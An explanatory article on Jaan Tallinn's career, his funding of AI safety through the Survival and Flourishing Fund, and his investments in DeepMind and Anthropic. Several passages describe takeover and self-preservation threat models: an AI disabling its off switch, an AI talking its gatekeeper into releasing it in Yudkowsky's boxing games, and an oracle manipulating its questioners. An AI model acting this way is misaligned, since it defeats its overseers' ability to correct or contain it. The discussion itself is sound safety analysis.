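# Jaan Tallinn as funder of AI safety, co-founder of risk institutes and investor in AI companies

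## Who is Jaan Tallinn, and how did he come to work on AI risk?

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet calling program Skype. He has since become a leading private donor to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, especially by escaping human control. He co-founded two organisations that deal with such dangers, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States. He also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, which later built some of the most capable AI models.

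These roles are in tension, which became very public in late 2026. In September the Estonian business daily Äripäev put his fortune at 10.3 billion euros, the largest in the country, and counted his stake in Anthropic for the first time, according to *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026) in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business paper in Estonia. Forbes estimated more than $20 billion after Anthropic's stock market listing in November. A few weeks later Tallinn called for a moratorium on training further AI models, with existing ones staying in use, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026).

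The extinction he has in mind is one kind of existential risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, wrote in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing extreme technological risk* that the centre defined such a risk as a threat that might wipe out humanity, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to flourish. Tallinn's main candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. The companies closest to building superintelligence are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models of their time. The best known in 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

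### From computer games to Skype

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia and expected to spend his life working on weapons in a scientific institute, he told the science website Edge in 2015. He got into computing through a classmate's father, whose government job let him give a few bright children time on mainframe computers, according to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile in Popular Science. In 1989 he and some schoolmates sold a simple action game to a buyer in Sweden for about $5,000. Because the Soviet rouble was collapsing, this was a fortune, and it kept them in the games business for a decade. During that time he also studied physics at the University of Tartu.

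Their studio, Bluemoon, depended on clever programming for slow machines. When graphics cards arrived, storytelling began to matter more than code, and by 1999 the studio was close to bankruptcy. Its founders took remote jobs with the Swedish telecoms company Tele2 and moved into internet programming, where they joined Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis, both former Tele2 employees.

Kazaa, which came first, let people copy files, mostly music, directly from one another's computers. In this peer-to-peer design, no central computer has to hold the files. Tallinn led the Estonian team that wrote the underlying technology, FastTrack, which had about 2.4 million people connected at any one time in 2003. Copyright lawsuits followed on three continents. Tallinn gave depositions, but the suits targeted the companies, and he was formally only a contractor.

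Skype began in late 2002 as a plan by Zennström and Friis's company, Joltid, to build a network for sharing Wi-Fi connections. It was called Skyper, short for "sky peer". The team meant to attract users by adding somebody else's calling software, but none of the programs they tried worked properly behind firewalls. The new standard for internet calls also needed a provider to set up a server for each user, much as email does, and providers had little reason to do so before there were users. So the team wrote its own peer-to-peer program, which let callers start the network themselves, and then dropped the Wi-Fi idea. Seven people received founding shares in the new company, and Tallinn built much of the software behind the application. Skype launched in August 2003. eBay bought it two years later for $2.6 billion, and Tallinn sold his shares in that deal.

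He invested part of this first fortune in start-ups, and at some point he moved heavily into cryptocurrency. By 2020 he held most of his personal wealth in that form, Kahn (2020) reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, an article for Fortune. Kahn was covering Tallinn's gift of 350 units of ether and 50 bitcoins, together worth about $750,000 when he handed them over, to Faculty, a London AI company in which he already held shares. The gift was for research on making present-day AI systems fairer and easier to understand. Selling the coins first would have brought a capital gains tax bill and left less to give. Because he held so much of his wealth in cryptocurrency, the sum he could afford to give away depended a good deal on the price of bitcoin and ether for some years.

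### Yudkowsky's essays

Tallinn was still at Skype and looking for something to do next when he came across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist in California. Tallinn dates this to 2007 or 2008. Popular Science gives 2007 and says the essay he read was "Staring into the Singularity", in which Yudkowsky predicted that human civilisation would end within thirty years, when superintelligence arrived.

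Yudkowsky had written over a thousand essays and posts, many of them on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, where they appeared in no useful order for a newcomer. Tallinn wrote software that collected the posts, sorted them by date and added notes on which links were worth following. It also cut off each comment thread at the point where Yudkowsky stopped replying. The reading took Tallinn most of a year.

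Tallinn then wrote to Yudkowsky and introduced himself: "i'm jaan, one of the founding engineers of skype". He said that preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence was one of the top tasks for humanity, and that he wanted to help. In 2009 they met at a bakery café in Millbrae, near San Francisco, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn wrote a cheque for $5,000 to Yudkowsky's employer, a small non-profit then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

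DeepMind was founded in 2010, a year after the meeting in Millbrae, so Tallinn was already alarmed when he invested in it. This conflicts with Kahn's account, which traces Tallinn's worry to his experience as an early investor in the company.

Tallinn was won over by the claim that powerful AI will not turn out well by default, and that somebody has to work to make it go well. In his conversation with Edge, he explained that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, and that their speed and hands have little to do with it. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their future now depends on what people decide. Anyone who builds machines more intelligent than humans risks putting humans in the same position as gorillas.

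Tallinn worries that a machine could be dangerous without being hostile, if it is very good at steering the world towards a goal that differs slightly from what people want. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible concludes that the atoms in human bodies would serve as raw material.

Tallinn thinks people can't rely on noticing a fault and fixing it in the next version, as they do with other technology, once a system is capable enough to model its own makers. Such a system would work out that it has an off switch and that, whatever its goal, it will do worse at it when switched off. It therefore has a reason to disable the switch. The research problem of building AI that accepts correction is called corrigibility. There may also be few later versions in which to fix anything if AI speeds up its own development. The mathematician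 I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultra-intelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", a passage that CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* retells. The modern term is recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI to build better AI, which then does the same again, faster.

Tallinn adds his own explanation of why people tend to trust technology. He considers technology neutral and thinks it has mostly served people well because the market rewards companies for making things people want. Military projects already lack that feedback, and a sufficiently powerful technology might lack it too, in which case only thinking ahead would help. His model for thinking ahead is the report in which Manhattan Project scientists worked out whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire.

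One objection to these concerns is that a machine without a body can do little harm. When Tallinn heard this over dinner at a Cambridge college in 2018, he answered that he could do a lot of damage himself from a basement with an internet connection. Another objection is that people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky tested this in chat sessions where he played a confined AI and someone else played its gatekeeper. He says he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three sessions out of five. The evidence is weak because there were few sessions and Yudkowsky reported the results himself, but it suggests that a human gatekeeper is a poor safeguard.

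Other critics accept that the problem may be real but dispute its priority. Terah Lyons, who then ran the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, told Popular Science that biased algorithms and similar faults needed attention first. She also thought that some of this near-term work would help prepare for problems with superintelligence. Her objection doesn't refute the argument about goals and off switches, but it does bear on where a donor's next dollar should go. Tallinn calls himself a convinced consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, and he looked for the cause where one more person would make the most difference. He did not expect to change much about inequality or global warming. Hardly anyone was working on existential risk, and his work on Skype meant he could bring the cause credibility as well as money.

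### The first grants

The groups Tallinn began to support were tiny. The Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, had received more than $600,000 from him by 2018. By April 2026 MIRI credited him with over $1.6 million, including matching funds. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom had founded, had received more than $310,000 from him by 2018. These sums are small compared with what he has given since 2017, but few people were funding such work at the time.

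Tallinn deliberately spread his money among organisations with different approaches, hoping that one approach might work. In 2018 he was backing 11 such organisations. He also introduced their people to each other and tried to keep them from working in isolation.

The grants supported researchers such as Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher at the Oxford institute. In a 2012 paper with Bostrom, he examined an "oracle", a superintelligence that is physically isolated and allowed only to answer questions. Even an oracle could do harm by manipulating the people who question it, so Armstrong suggested limiting the length of conversations and banning questions whose answers might upend the world order. He also worked on the off switch. An AI that prefers to keep running will guard the switch, while one that prefers to be off may press it and make itself useless. The AI therefore has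 to be exactly indifferent or, as Tallinn puts it, "assign equal value" to the world with it and the world without it. Indifference would not help much if the AI had already copied itself across the internet. Other researchers hoped to have AI learn human values from human behaviour, which is difficult because people often say one thing and mean another.

### Two institutes

In 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, and they talked about catastrophic risk and how little research there was on it. CSER (2021) dates its beginnings to that ride. Price already knew Martin Rees, the astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, who had published a book on the subject almost a decade before. Price explains in *My Route to Existential Risk* that Rees worried most about biotechnology. Price brought Rees and Tallinn together.

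Tallinn presented his case to a Cambridge audience in a February 2012 lecture, recorded in *The intelligence stairway*, a page of the university's Centre for Science and Policy. By June the three men had formed a "Cambridge Project for Existential Risk". Their founding statement, published in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), covered AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. They wrote that the seriousness of these risks was hard to assess, and that this was itself a reason for concern, given the stakes. The university announced the plan that November, with a launch to follow in 2013, according to Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012).

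Tallinn gave close to $200,000 to start CSER. By 2018 it had about twenty researchers, who studied climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons as well as AI. Tallinn told Popular Science that the other subjects were "really just gateway drugs", meaning that worries people already shared might lead them to AI, the one he cared about most. It would be unfair to describe the whole centre that way, because Rees had long been concerned about biotechnology. Tallinn also benefited from CSER's place at Cambridge, because AI risk attracted cranks, as he admitted, and the university's name made it harder to dismiss. In 2026 CSER is still a research centre of the university and covers the same broad range of subjects.

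Tallinn co-founded FLI in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who leads it, and with Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna and Anthony Aguirre. He still sits on its board, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*. FLI aims to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from extreme risks. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, which made it a funder of AI safety research almost from the start. Over time it has come to campaign much more than CSER does. It runs public education campaigns and has used open letters to call for a pause in training the largest models and, in October 2025, for a ban on developing superintelligence.

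Tallinn sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and on the Board of Sponsors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His time on the European Commission's expert group on AI and on the Estonian president's academic advisory board had ended by December 2023, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI. The Future of Life Institute lists him as serving on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, but that body delivered its final report in September 2024, so this post has probably ended too.

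## How does he give his money away, and who receives it?

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) publicly committed to giving away a minimum sum each year from 2020 to 2024. The minimum was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency he owned. He counts only endpoint grants, meaning money that reaches the organisation doing the work, excluding overhead. Using the lowest price favours the donor, because a one-day drop in ether can reduce the minimum for the whole year.

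Ether's lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, which put Tallinn's obligation for the year at $14.4 million. He reported giving $22 million (*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, 2022). About $1.9 million of this went to funds that pass money on to others. He acknowledged that some of that money might not belong in the total, but he had exceeded his obligation by much more than $1.9 million. In 2024, ether's low was $2,100 and his obligation was $42 million. He reported giving $51 million, plus $2.0 million for administration and grant-making software (*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, 2025).

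Tallinn kept giving after the pledge ended. In the first quarter of 2025 he made over $4 million in new endpoint grants, and he promised at least $10 million to that year's main grant round. A reader asked whether he had a plan for spending the rest, given how soon he thinks AI might change everything. He had no plan, and replied that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on. Another reader asked why a European gives so much in the United States. Tallinn answered that he finds more options there, and that when he took up AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived around San Francisco, with a few in Oxford.

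### The channels

At first much of the money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that the mathematician Andrew Critch co-founded. In 2019 BERI used about $2 million of Tallinn's donations to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Critch set up with Tallinn's support. SFF now organises most of the grant rounds Tallinn pays for. It calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects and evaluates applications, and donors then decide what to pay. Its 2019 grants came out of its own charitable account. From 2020 it also made recommendations directly to Tallinn and, for smaller sums, to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

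The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds have grown a great deal, according to figures in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and later notices. The totals below include other donors' money.

| Year | Total of SFF's grant rounds |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |
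| 2026 | $63.6 million (main round only) |

These rounds made up less than half of the $51 million he reported giving in 2024. He also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of over $10 million whose other backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

The 2023 figure includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, which ran alongside SFF's second round that year. (It has no connection with Lightspeed Venture Partners, which invested in Anthropic.) The two programmes had similar applicants but different evaluators, and Tallinn was the largest donor to both, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightspeed was meant to be quick, and applicants who couldn't wait 60 days could ask for a "venture grant", which certain evaluators could approve immediately, according to the launch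 post *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th*.

Those evaluators drew on an older SFF scheme called speculation grants. Tallinn gives trusted people, called "speculators", individual budgets from which they can approve urgent requests without waiting for a round. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that he had received $200,000 to hand out as he saw fit. By February 2025, about 40 speculators had some $20 million between them, up from $4 million at the start, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of them.

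A speculator's budget depends on how evaluators later judge the speculator's grants. SFF gives the example of Alice, a speculator who has $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it to an institute. If the evaluators in the next full round think well of that grant, and Tallinn has set aside enough money for rewards, Alice might get $99,000 back, bringing her budget to $249,000. If they think the grant was wasted, her budget shrinks. The money is never hers, so she can gain only more say over later grants.

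In 2024 SFF added an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. It consists of Tallinn, SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters, according to SFF's description as copied by Longterm Wiki, a website that collects data on the field. Tallinn helps choose these grants himself, whereas in the main rounds he mostly relies on the judgment of people he has selected.

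### The S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its main grantmaking method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), applicants fill in one form, which also counts as a request for a speculation grant. They need such a grant to be guaranteed consideration in the full round, although an evaluator can occasionally admit an applicant without one.

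The evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each applicant they consider instead of voting yes or no. The curve shows how much good each further dollar would do. It usually falls, because an organisation spends its first dollars on whatever it needs most. A recommender can draw the curve by stating the value of the first dollar and the sum at which another dollar would be worth nothing. The recommenders then read each other's notes, discuss the applicants and change their curves if somebody convinces them.

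Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct the next dollar. Software then spends an imaginary budget in small steps. At each step, it gives some money to the recommender Tallinn values most and passes it on to the applicant where that recommender thinks it would do the most good. It then adjusts every curve to account for the money already spent. When the budget runs out, Tallinn reviews the result and can still change the amounts.

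In an invented example, a donor has $60,000 and trusts two recommenders, Anna and Ben, equally, so they take turns allocating $10,000 at a time. A laboratory, a training course and a magazine have applied for money. The table rates, on an arbitrary scale, what Anna and Ben each think the first, second, third and fourth $10,000 would be worth to each applicant.

| | Laboratory | Course | Magazine |
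|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 3, 0 | 8, 5, 2, 0 |

Anna goes first and picks the laboratory, which she rates at 10. Ben picks the course, which he rates at 9. Anna liked the course too, but it now has its first $10,000 and she rates the second at only 5, so she picks the laboratory again. Ben rates more money for the course at 6 and the magazine at 8, so he picks the magazine. On their last turns, Anna picks the laboratory (6) over the course (5), and Ben picks the course (6) over the magazine (5). The laboratory ends up with $30,000, the course with $20,000 and the magazine with $10,000.

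If the donor had listened to Anna alone, the laboratory would have got $40,000, the course $20,000 and the magazine nothing. With Ben involved, the magazine gets money even though Anna thinks it worthless. This is intentional, because SFF would rather fund something that one recommender is excited about than something that all of them find acceptable. Anna can try to change Ben's mind, and if she fails she can publicly disown the grant. In 2025 at least two recommenders disowned a $667,000 grant to a company called Ovelle Bio, but the grant stayed on the list.

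This design suits a field where nobody knows which approach will work, and it resembles Tallinn's early habit of backing several approaches at once. It's less suited to weeding out harmful projects. Tallinn has said the recommenders often argue about whether a grant would help or hurt. But in the example, the lowest value Anna can give the magazine is zero, so judging it dangerous has no more effect than judging it useless unless she persuades Ben or the donor.

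### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025. Six served on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track for work that keeps AI from concentrating authority in a few hands, and three on a Fairness Track for uses of AI that help people with little power. SFF recommended $34.33 million, more than the $10 million to $20 million it had expected. Longterm Wiki estimates that about 86% of the total went to AI safety.

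The Freedom Track grew the most. SFF had planned $2 million to $4 million for it, but its three recommenders directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six on the Main Track. They also supported applications that weren't about freedom, and SFF admitted that the tracks had lost much of their meaning.

The largest recommendation, $2.04 million, was for the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast scenario "AI 2027". The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, came next with $1.64 million, followed by MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, with $1.61 million. SecureDNA, a project against the misuse of synthetic DNA, was recommended for $1.5 million. Several of the smallest grants were about $30,000.

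Some of this money came as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other people give as well. For example, SFF recommended $1,133,000 for Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Palisade had already received $205,000 of this as a speculation grant. The rest was a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would add a dollar for every dollar Palisade raised elsewhere by 31 March 2026, up to $928,000.

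Applicants choose the rate, from 25 cents to four dollars of Tallinn's money per outside dollar. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to collect its $696,000. The software takes the expected outside money into account and gives an advantage to applicants who accept a match. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 total. Tallinn called them an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely, because demand for SFF's funds had become "ridiculously contested". He said correctly that applicants were free to ignore the option, but those who did went without the advantage.

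### The 2026 round

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including $14 million to $28 million in its main round. The main round totaled $63.64 million. A large part of the difference came from a second big donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The grants SFF lists add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including $9 million in matching pledges, and about $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share was about the same as in 2025, but still above the range SFF had announced for the main round.

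His largest single grant, $2.7 million, was for Oath Technologies, a project funded through the non-profit Convergent Research. METR, which tests what frontier models can do, was allocated $2.2 million, more than half of it as a matching pledge. PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, was allocated $1 million from Tallinn and about half as much from Moskovitz. That grant fits Tallinn's recent interest in building public demand for rules. The largest recipient overall was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Most of its $3.7 million came from Moskovitz.

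The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also opened three smaller rounds on new themes, each with $2 million to $4 million and separate recommenders who know the subject. The rounds cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, meaning technology that improves people's bodies and minds. SFF presents all three as a way to reach groups that its earlier rounds had overlooked, but it also links them to AI. It argues that how people treat animals now may influence how AI systems treat other sentient beings later, and that enhanced humans might keep pace with AI. It planned to announce the results by the end of November 2026.

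Tallinn publishes a list of priorities for his giving. It has included liability laws for AI companies, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. He has since conceded that the list was out of date. Recommenders don't have to follow it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tells them that they may support work outside these areas, and that they sometimes will. They have done so from the start. In 2019 SFF gave $100,000 to a meditation project called Optimizing Awakening and Kindness, and in 2026 it recommended $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank. Tallinn can also make grants that the process did not endorse.

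For some goals he offers a prize instead of a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company behind SFF's software, has promised $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier labs to inspect each other's security before they release new models. Tallinn guarantees $5 million of this and will add up to $5 million more if others contribute.

### What critics can fairly say

The field is small, so the people who judge applications often know the applicants, and some are applicants themselves. In early 2021, SFF recommended $898,000 for the research of Andrew Critch, its founder. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the speculation grants, leads Lightcone Infrastructure. Tallinn has also followed SFF's recommendations to fund FLI and CSER, the two institutes he co-founded.

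SFF's main defence is openness. It publishes most of its final recommendations, with the amounts, and the names of most recommenders, who may also publish their own inputs. To prevent speculators who also serve as recommenders from grading their own speculation grants, the software leaves out their ratings when it grades those grants. The 2025 figures for MIRI are also fairly reassuring. Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, sat on the Main Track, but only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.61 million came from that track. Nearly all the rest came from the Freedom Track.

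But such rules can't do much about friendship or shared opinions. SFF says that its recommenders change regularly, and the Main Track brought in new names between 2024 and 2025. The other two tracks changed less. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman, who all served again in 2025. Because the process relies on one enthusiastic supporter per grant, anyone who is invited back has a lot of power.

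A round takes six to eight months, and applicants can't count on getting money, even if they have been funded before. They must also apply again for each round. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, got a recommendation of $1.2 million in early 2021 and one of $5,000 in 2026. Speculation grants shorten the wait, since most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. But even an urgent request needs the full application, which is too much work for a group that ends up with a few thousand dollars.

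The most serious worry is how much of the field depends on Tallinn. One of the 2024 recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warned in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that funding had not kept up with the field's growth since ChatGPT. A group that Tallinn's recommenders turn down may therefore have few other sources of money. SFF has tried to widen the choice through matching pledges, which push applicants towards other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists grants that its recommenders would have made with more money, so that others could fund them. Moskovitz's arrival in 2026 widened the choice more than either of these measures.

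Much more money may come from Anthropic's seven founders. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth nearly $80 billion in October 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Nobody knows how much of it would go to AI safety. Much of Tallinn's present wealth also comes from Anthropic, which made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Moskovitz was an early investor in the company as well. The field may soon have many more donors, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would hurt most of them at once.

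## Why did he invest in AI labs he considers dangerous, and what influence did it bring?

Tallinn expected AI companies to find money with or without him, and he wanted some of it to come from people who worried about the result. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in an April 2023 interview with Semafor, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. By then he had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups.

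If a young company gets part of its starting money from an investor who will accept delays for the sake of safety, it needs less from investors who want a product quickly. The investor also gets to know the founders and may get a seat on the board. Both advantages are greatest at the beginning, when money is short and shareholders are few, and they shrink as the company grows. Tallinn's advantages shrank in roughly this way at both DeepMind and Anthropic.

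### DeepMind

Tallinn told the physicist and Manifold podcast host Steve Hsu in April 2026 that he had known Demis Hassabis since about 2011. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London and still runs it. In 2011 Tallinn already put the chance that an AI catastrophe would wipe out humanity at 10% or more, according to Деловые ведомости. He invested early in DeepMind and joined its board. His biography for the Singapore conference SCAI calls him a former "investor director", a director who represents investors. As a voting director, he had more formal power at DeepMind than he later had at Anthropic.

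Google bought DeepMind in 2014. That left no outside investors for a director to represent, so the board seat probably ended with the sale.

Tallinn told Hsu that Hassabis had planned for DeepMind to build up a comfortable lead, stop at some point, and use the time it had gained to work on safety. This only works if one company is far ahead, but OpenAI, and later Anthropic and xAI, joined the race. Because researchers and ideas move easily between companies, none of them gets far in front, and a company that stops alone drops out of the race. By Tallinn's own account, then, Anthropic, which he had helped to fund, is one of the companies that made Hassabis's plan unworkable.

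Tallinn still greatly respects Hassabis, but suspects that much of Hassabis's effort goes into navigating Google's internal politics. If even the head of the lab struggles to act freely, a former shareholder can't expect much influence.

### Anthropic

Tallinn met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. While Amodei worked at OpenAI, Tallinn met regularly with him and others there and offered to pay for safety research, but ultimately provided no money. Amodei and several colleagues then left to start Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI gave safety too little attention, according to people Semafor spoke to.

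Accounts differ on whether Amodei or Tallinn made contact first. Forbes.kz reports that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Semafor reports that Tallinn heard Amodei was leaving and contacted him immediately. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, a $124 million Series A. The lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms on which the others join, so the role brings influence beyond the money invested.

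He had doubts from the start. He was glad that a company focused on safety would exist, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", meaning that another strong competitor might make everyone go faster.

Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. He told Hsu that he saw a conflict of interest with his work at FLI, which campaigns for limits on companies like Anthropic. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had moved to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, because he wanted someone on the board who shared his worries. Muehlhauser joined and stepped down in 2024.

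Tallinn himself apparently became a board observer, someone who may attend meetings but has no vote. Hsu believed Tallinn had a permanent observer's seat, and Tallinn didn't correct him. He may have lost it since, because companies often end such arrangements when they list on a stock exchange. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) also quotes a New York Times article that used the past tense for the observer's role of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor.

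### "Plan A failed"

By April 2023 Tallinn had concluded that backing careful companies wasn't enough. FLI had just published its open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Disappointed, Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and complained that people in the industry were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem.

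He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the labs. It had held back its chatbot Claude to deal with safety concerns first, and had developed Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. But he was no longer sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power companies may use to train a model.

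The letter is the clearest test of his influence, because both his request and the companies' refusal were public. The refusal doesn't prove he had no influence, since a company could ignore a petition and still listen to an investor in private. Tallinn wouldn't tell Semafor what he and Amodei had discussed when Anthropic began.

### What the stake is worth

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at $1.27 trillion, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Forbes put Tallinn's stake at $18.3 billion at that price, which is about 1.4% of the company, or some 188 million shares. Each of Anthropic's seven founders has around 240 million shares, so Tallinn owns nearly four-fifths as many as a founder. Even if he had supplied the whole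 $124 million first round himself, his stake would be worth almost 150 times that.

The next day the shares fell to about $85, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reported.

| Share price | Value of about 188 million shares |
|---|---|
| $83.00 (price in the offering) | $15.6 billion |
| $97.17 (close on 19 November) | $18.3 billion |
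| about $85 (afternoon of 20 November) | $16.0 billion |

Äripäev estimated his entire fortune at 15.5 billion euros, or about $17 billion, which is less than Forbes's figure, according to Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026). The estimate came out on the morning of the listing, before trading began, and used the offering price of $83 a share. At that price, Forbes's count of his shares would leave between one and two billion dollars of Äripäev's total for everything else he owns. Forbes's own total of just over $20 billion leaves about as much, so most of the difference comes from the first day's rise in the share price.

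The $51 million he gave away in 2024 equals about 0.3% of the stake. The fall on 20 November alone cost him, on paper, about 45 times that amount. The comparison is a little unfair, because in 2024 the company was worth far less and its shares were hard to sell, but it shows how small his past grants are next to what he could give now.

His earlier pledge ended in 2024 and doesn't cover his Anthropic shares. Unlike the company's seven founders, he hasn't specified a portion of his stock to give away.

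Tallinn may not be able to sell much yet. Early shareholders usually agree not to sell for a set period after an offering, commonly 180 days. If that applies to him, most of this fortune will remain in shares until about May 2027. There can be exceptions, and each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering.

### How much say he has

Anthropic's seven founders own about 13% of the company but control 50.1% of the shareholder votes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. As long as the founders agree, Tallinn and all the other shareholders together can't outvote them. Amazon's and Google's stakes, together worth about $316 billion, are also far larger than his.

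Tallinn's influence would therefore have to come from persuasion, and the best recent case is Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from the public in April 2026 because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their systems. The decision was costly for a company that needed revenue, and Tallinn considered it the first serious exception to his rule that AI companies won't restrain themselves.

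When Hsu asked whether he had played a part in the decision, Tallinn said "not directly". He explained that Anthropic's board had grown and each stakeholder had less and less of a voice. Everything also moved so fast that it was hard to follow from outside the San Francisco area, and he lives in Estonia. He later said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

Tallinn's modesty about his influence is credible, because people who want to justify an investment usually claim more influence than they had. He may still have had indirect influence, for instance through the people he introduced or the research he funded, but outsiders can't measure it. The US government has had a more visible effect. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Trump administration stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, and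 that Tallinn called this a step in the right direction.

### Does he profit from what he warns about?

Tallinn plainly profits from AI. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal profiled him as a man who earns billions from a technology he fears, as Деловые ведомости put it. The important question is whether the money has changed what he says or does.

Tallinn likes to explain why some people in the industry dismiss the risks by quoting the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it's hard to explain something to a person whose job depends on not understanding it. The remark doesn't seem to apply to Tallinn himself, who has taken positions that a shareholder trying to protect the share price would not. As his stake grew, he went from supporting a six-month pause in 2023 to supporting a moratorium of no fixed length in December 2026, less than three weeks after the listing. He also welcomed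 a government order that kept one of his own company's products off the market.

A subtler objection is that strict rules could help Anthropic. Some people dismiss the industry's calls for regulation as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, and others consider the stark predictions a form of advertising, as Dina notes. A moratorium could indeed protect that lead if existing models stayed in use and nobody was allowed to train new ones.

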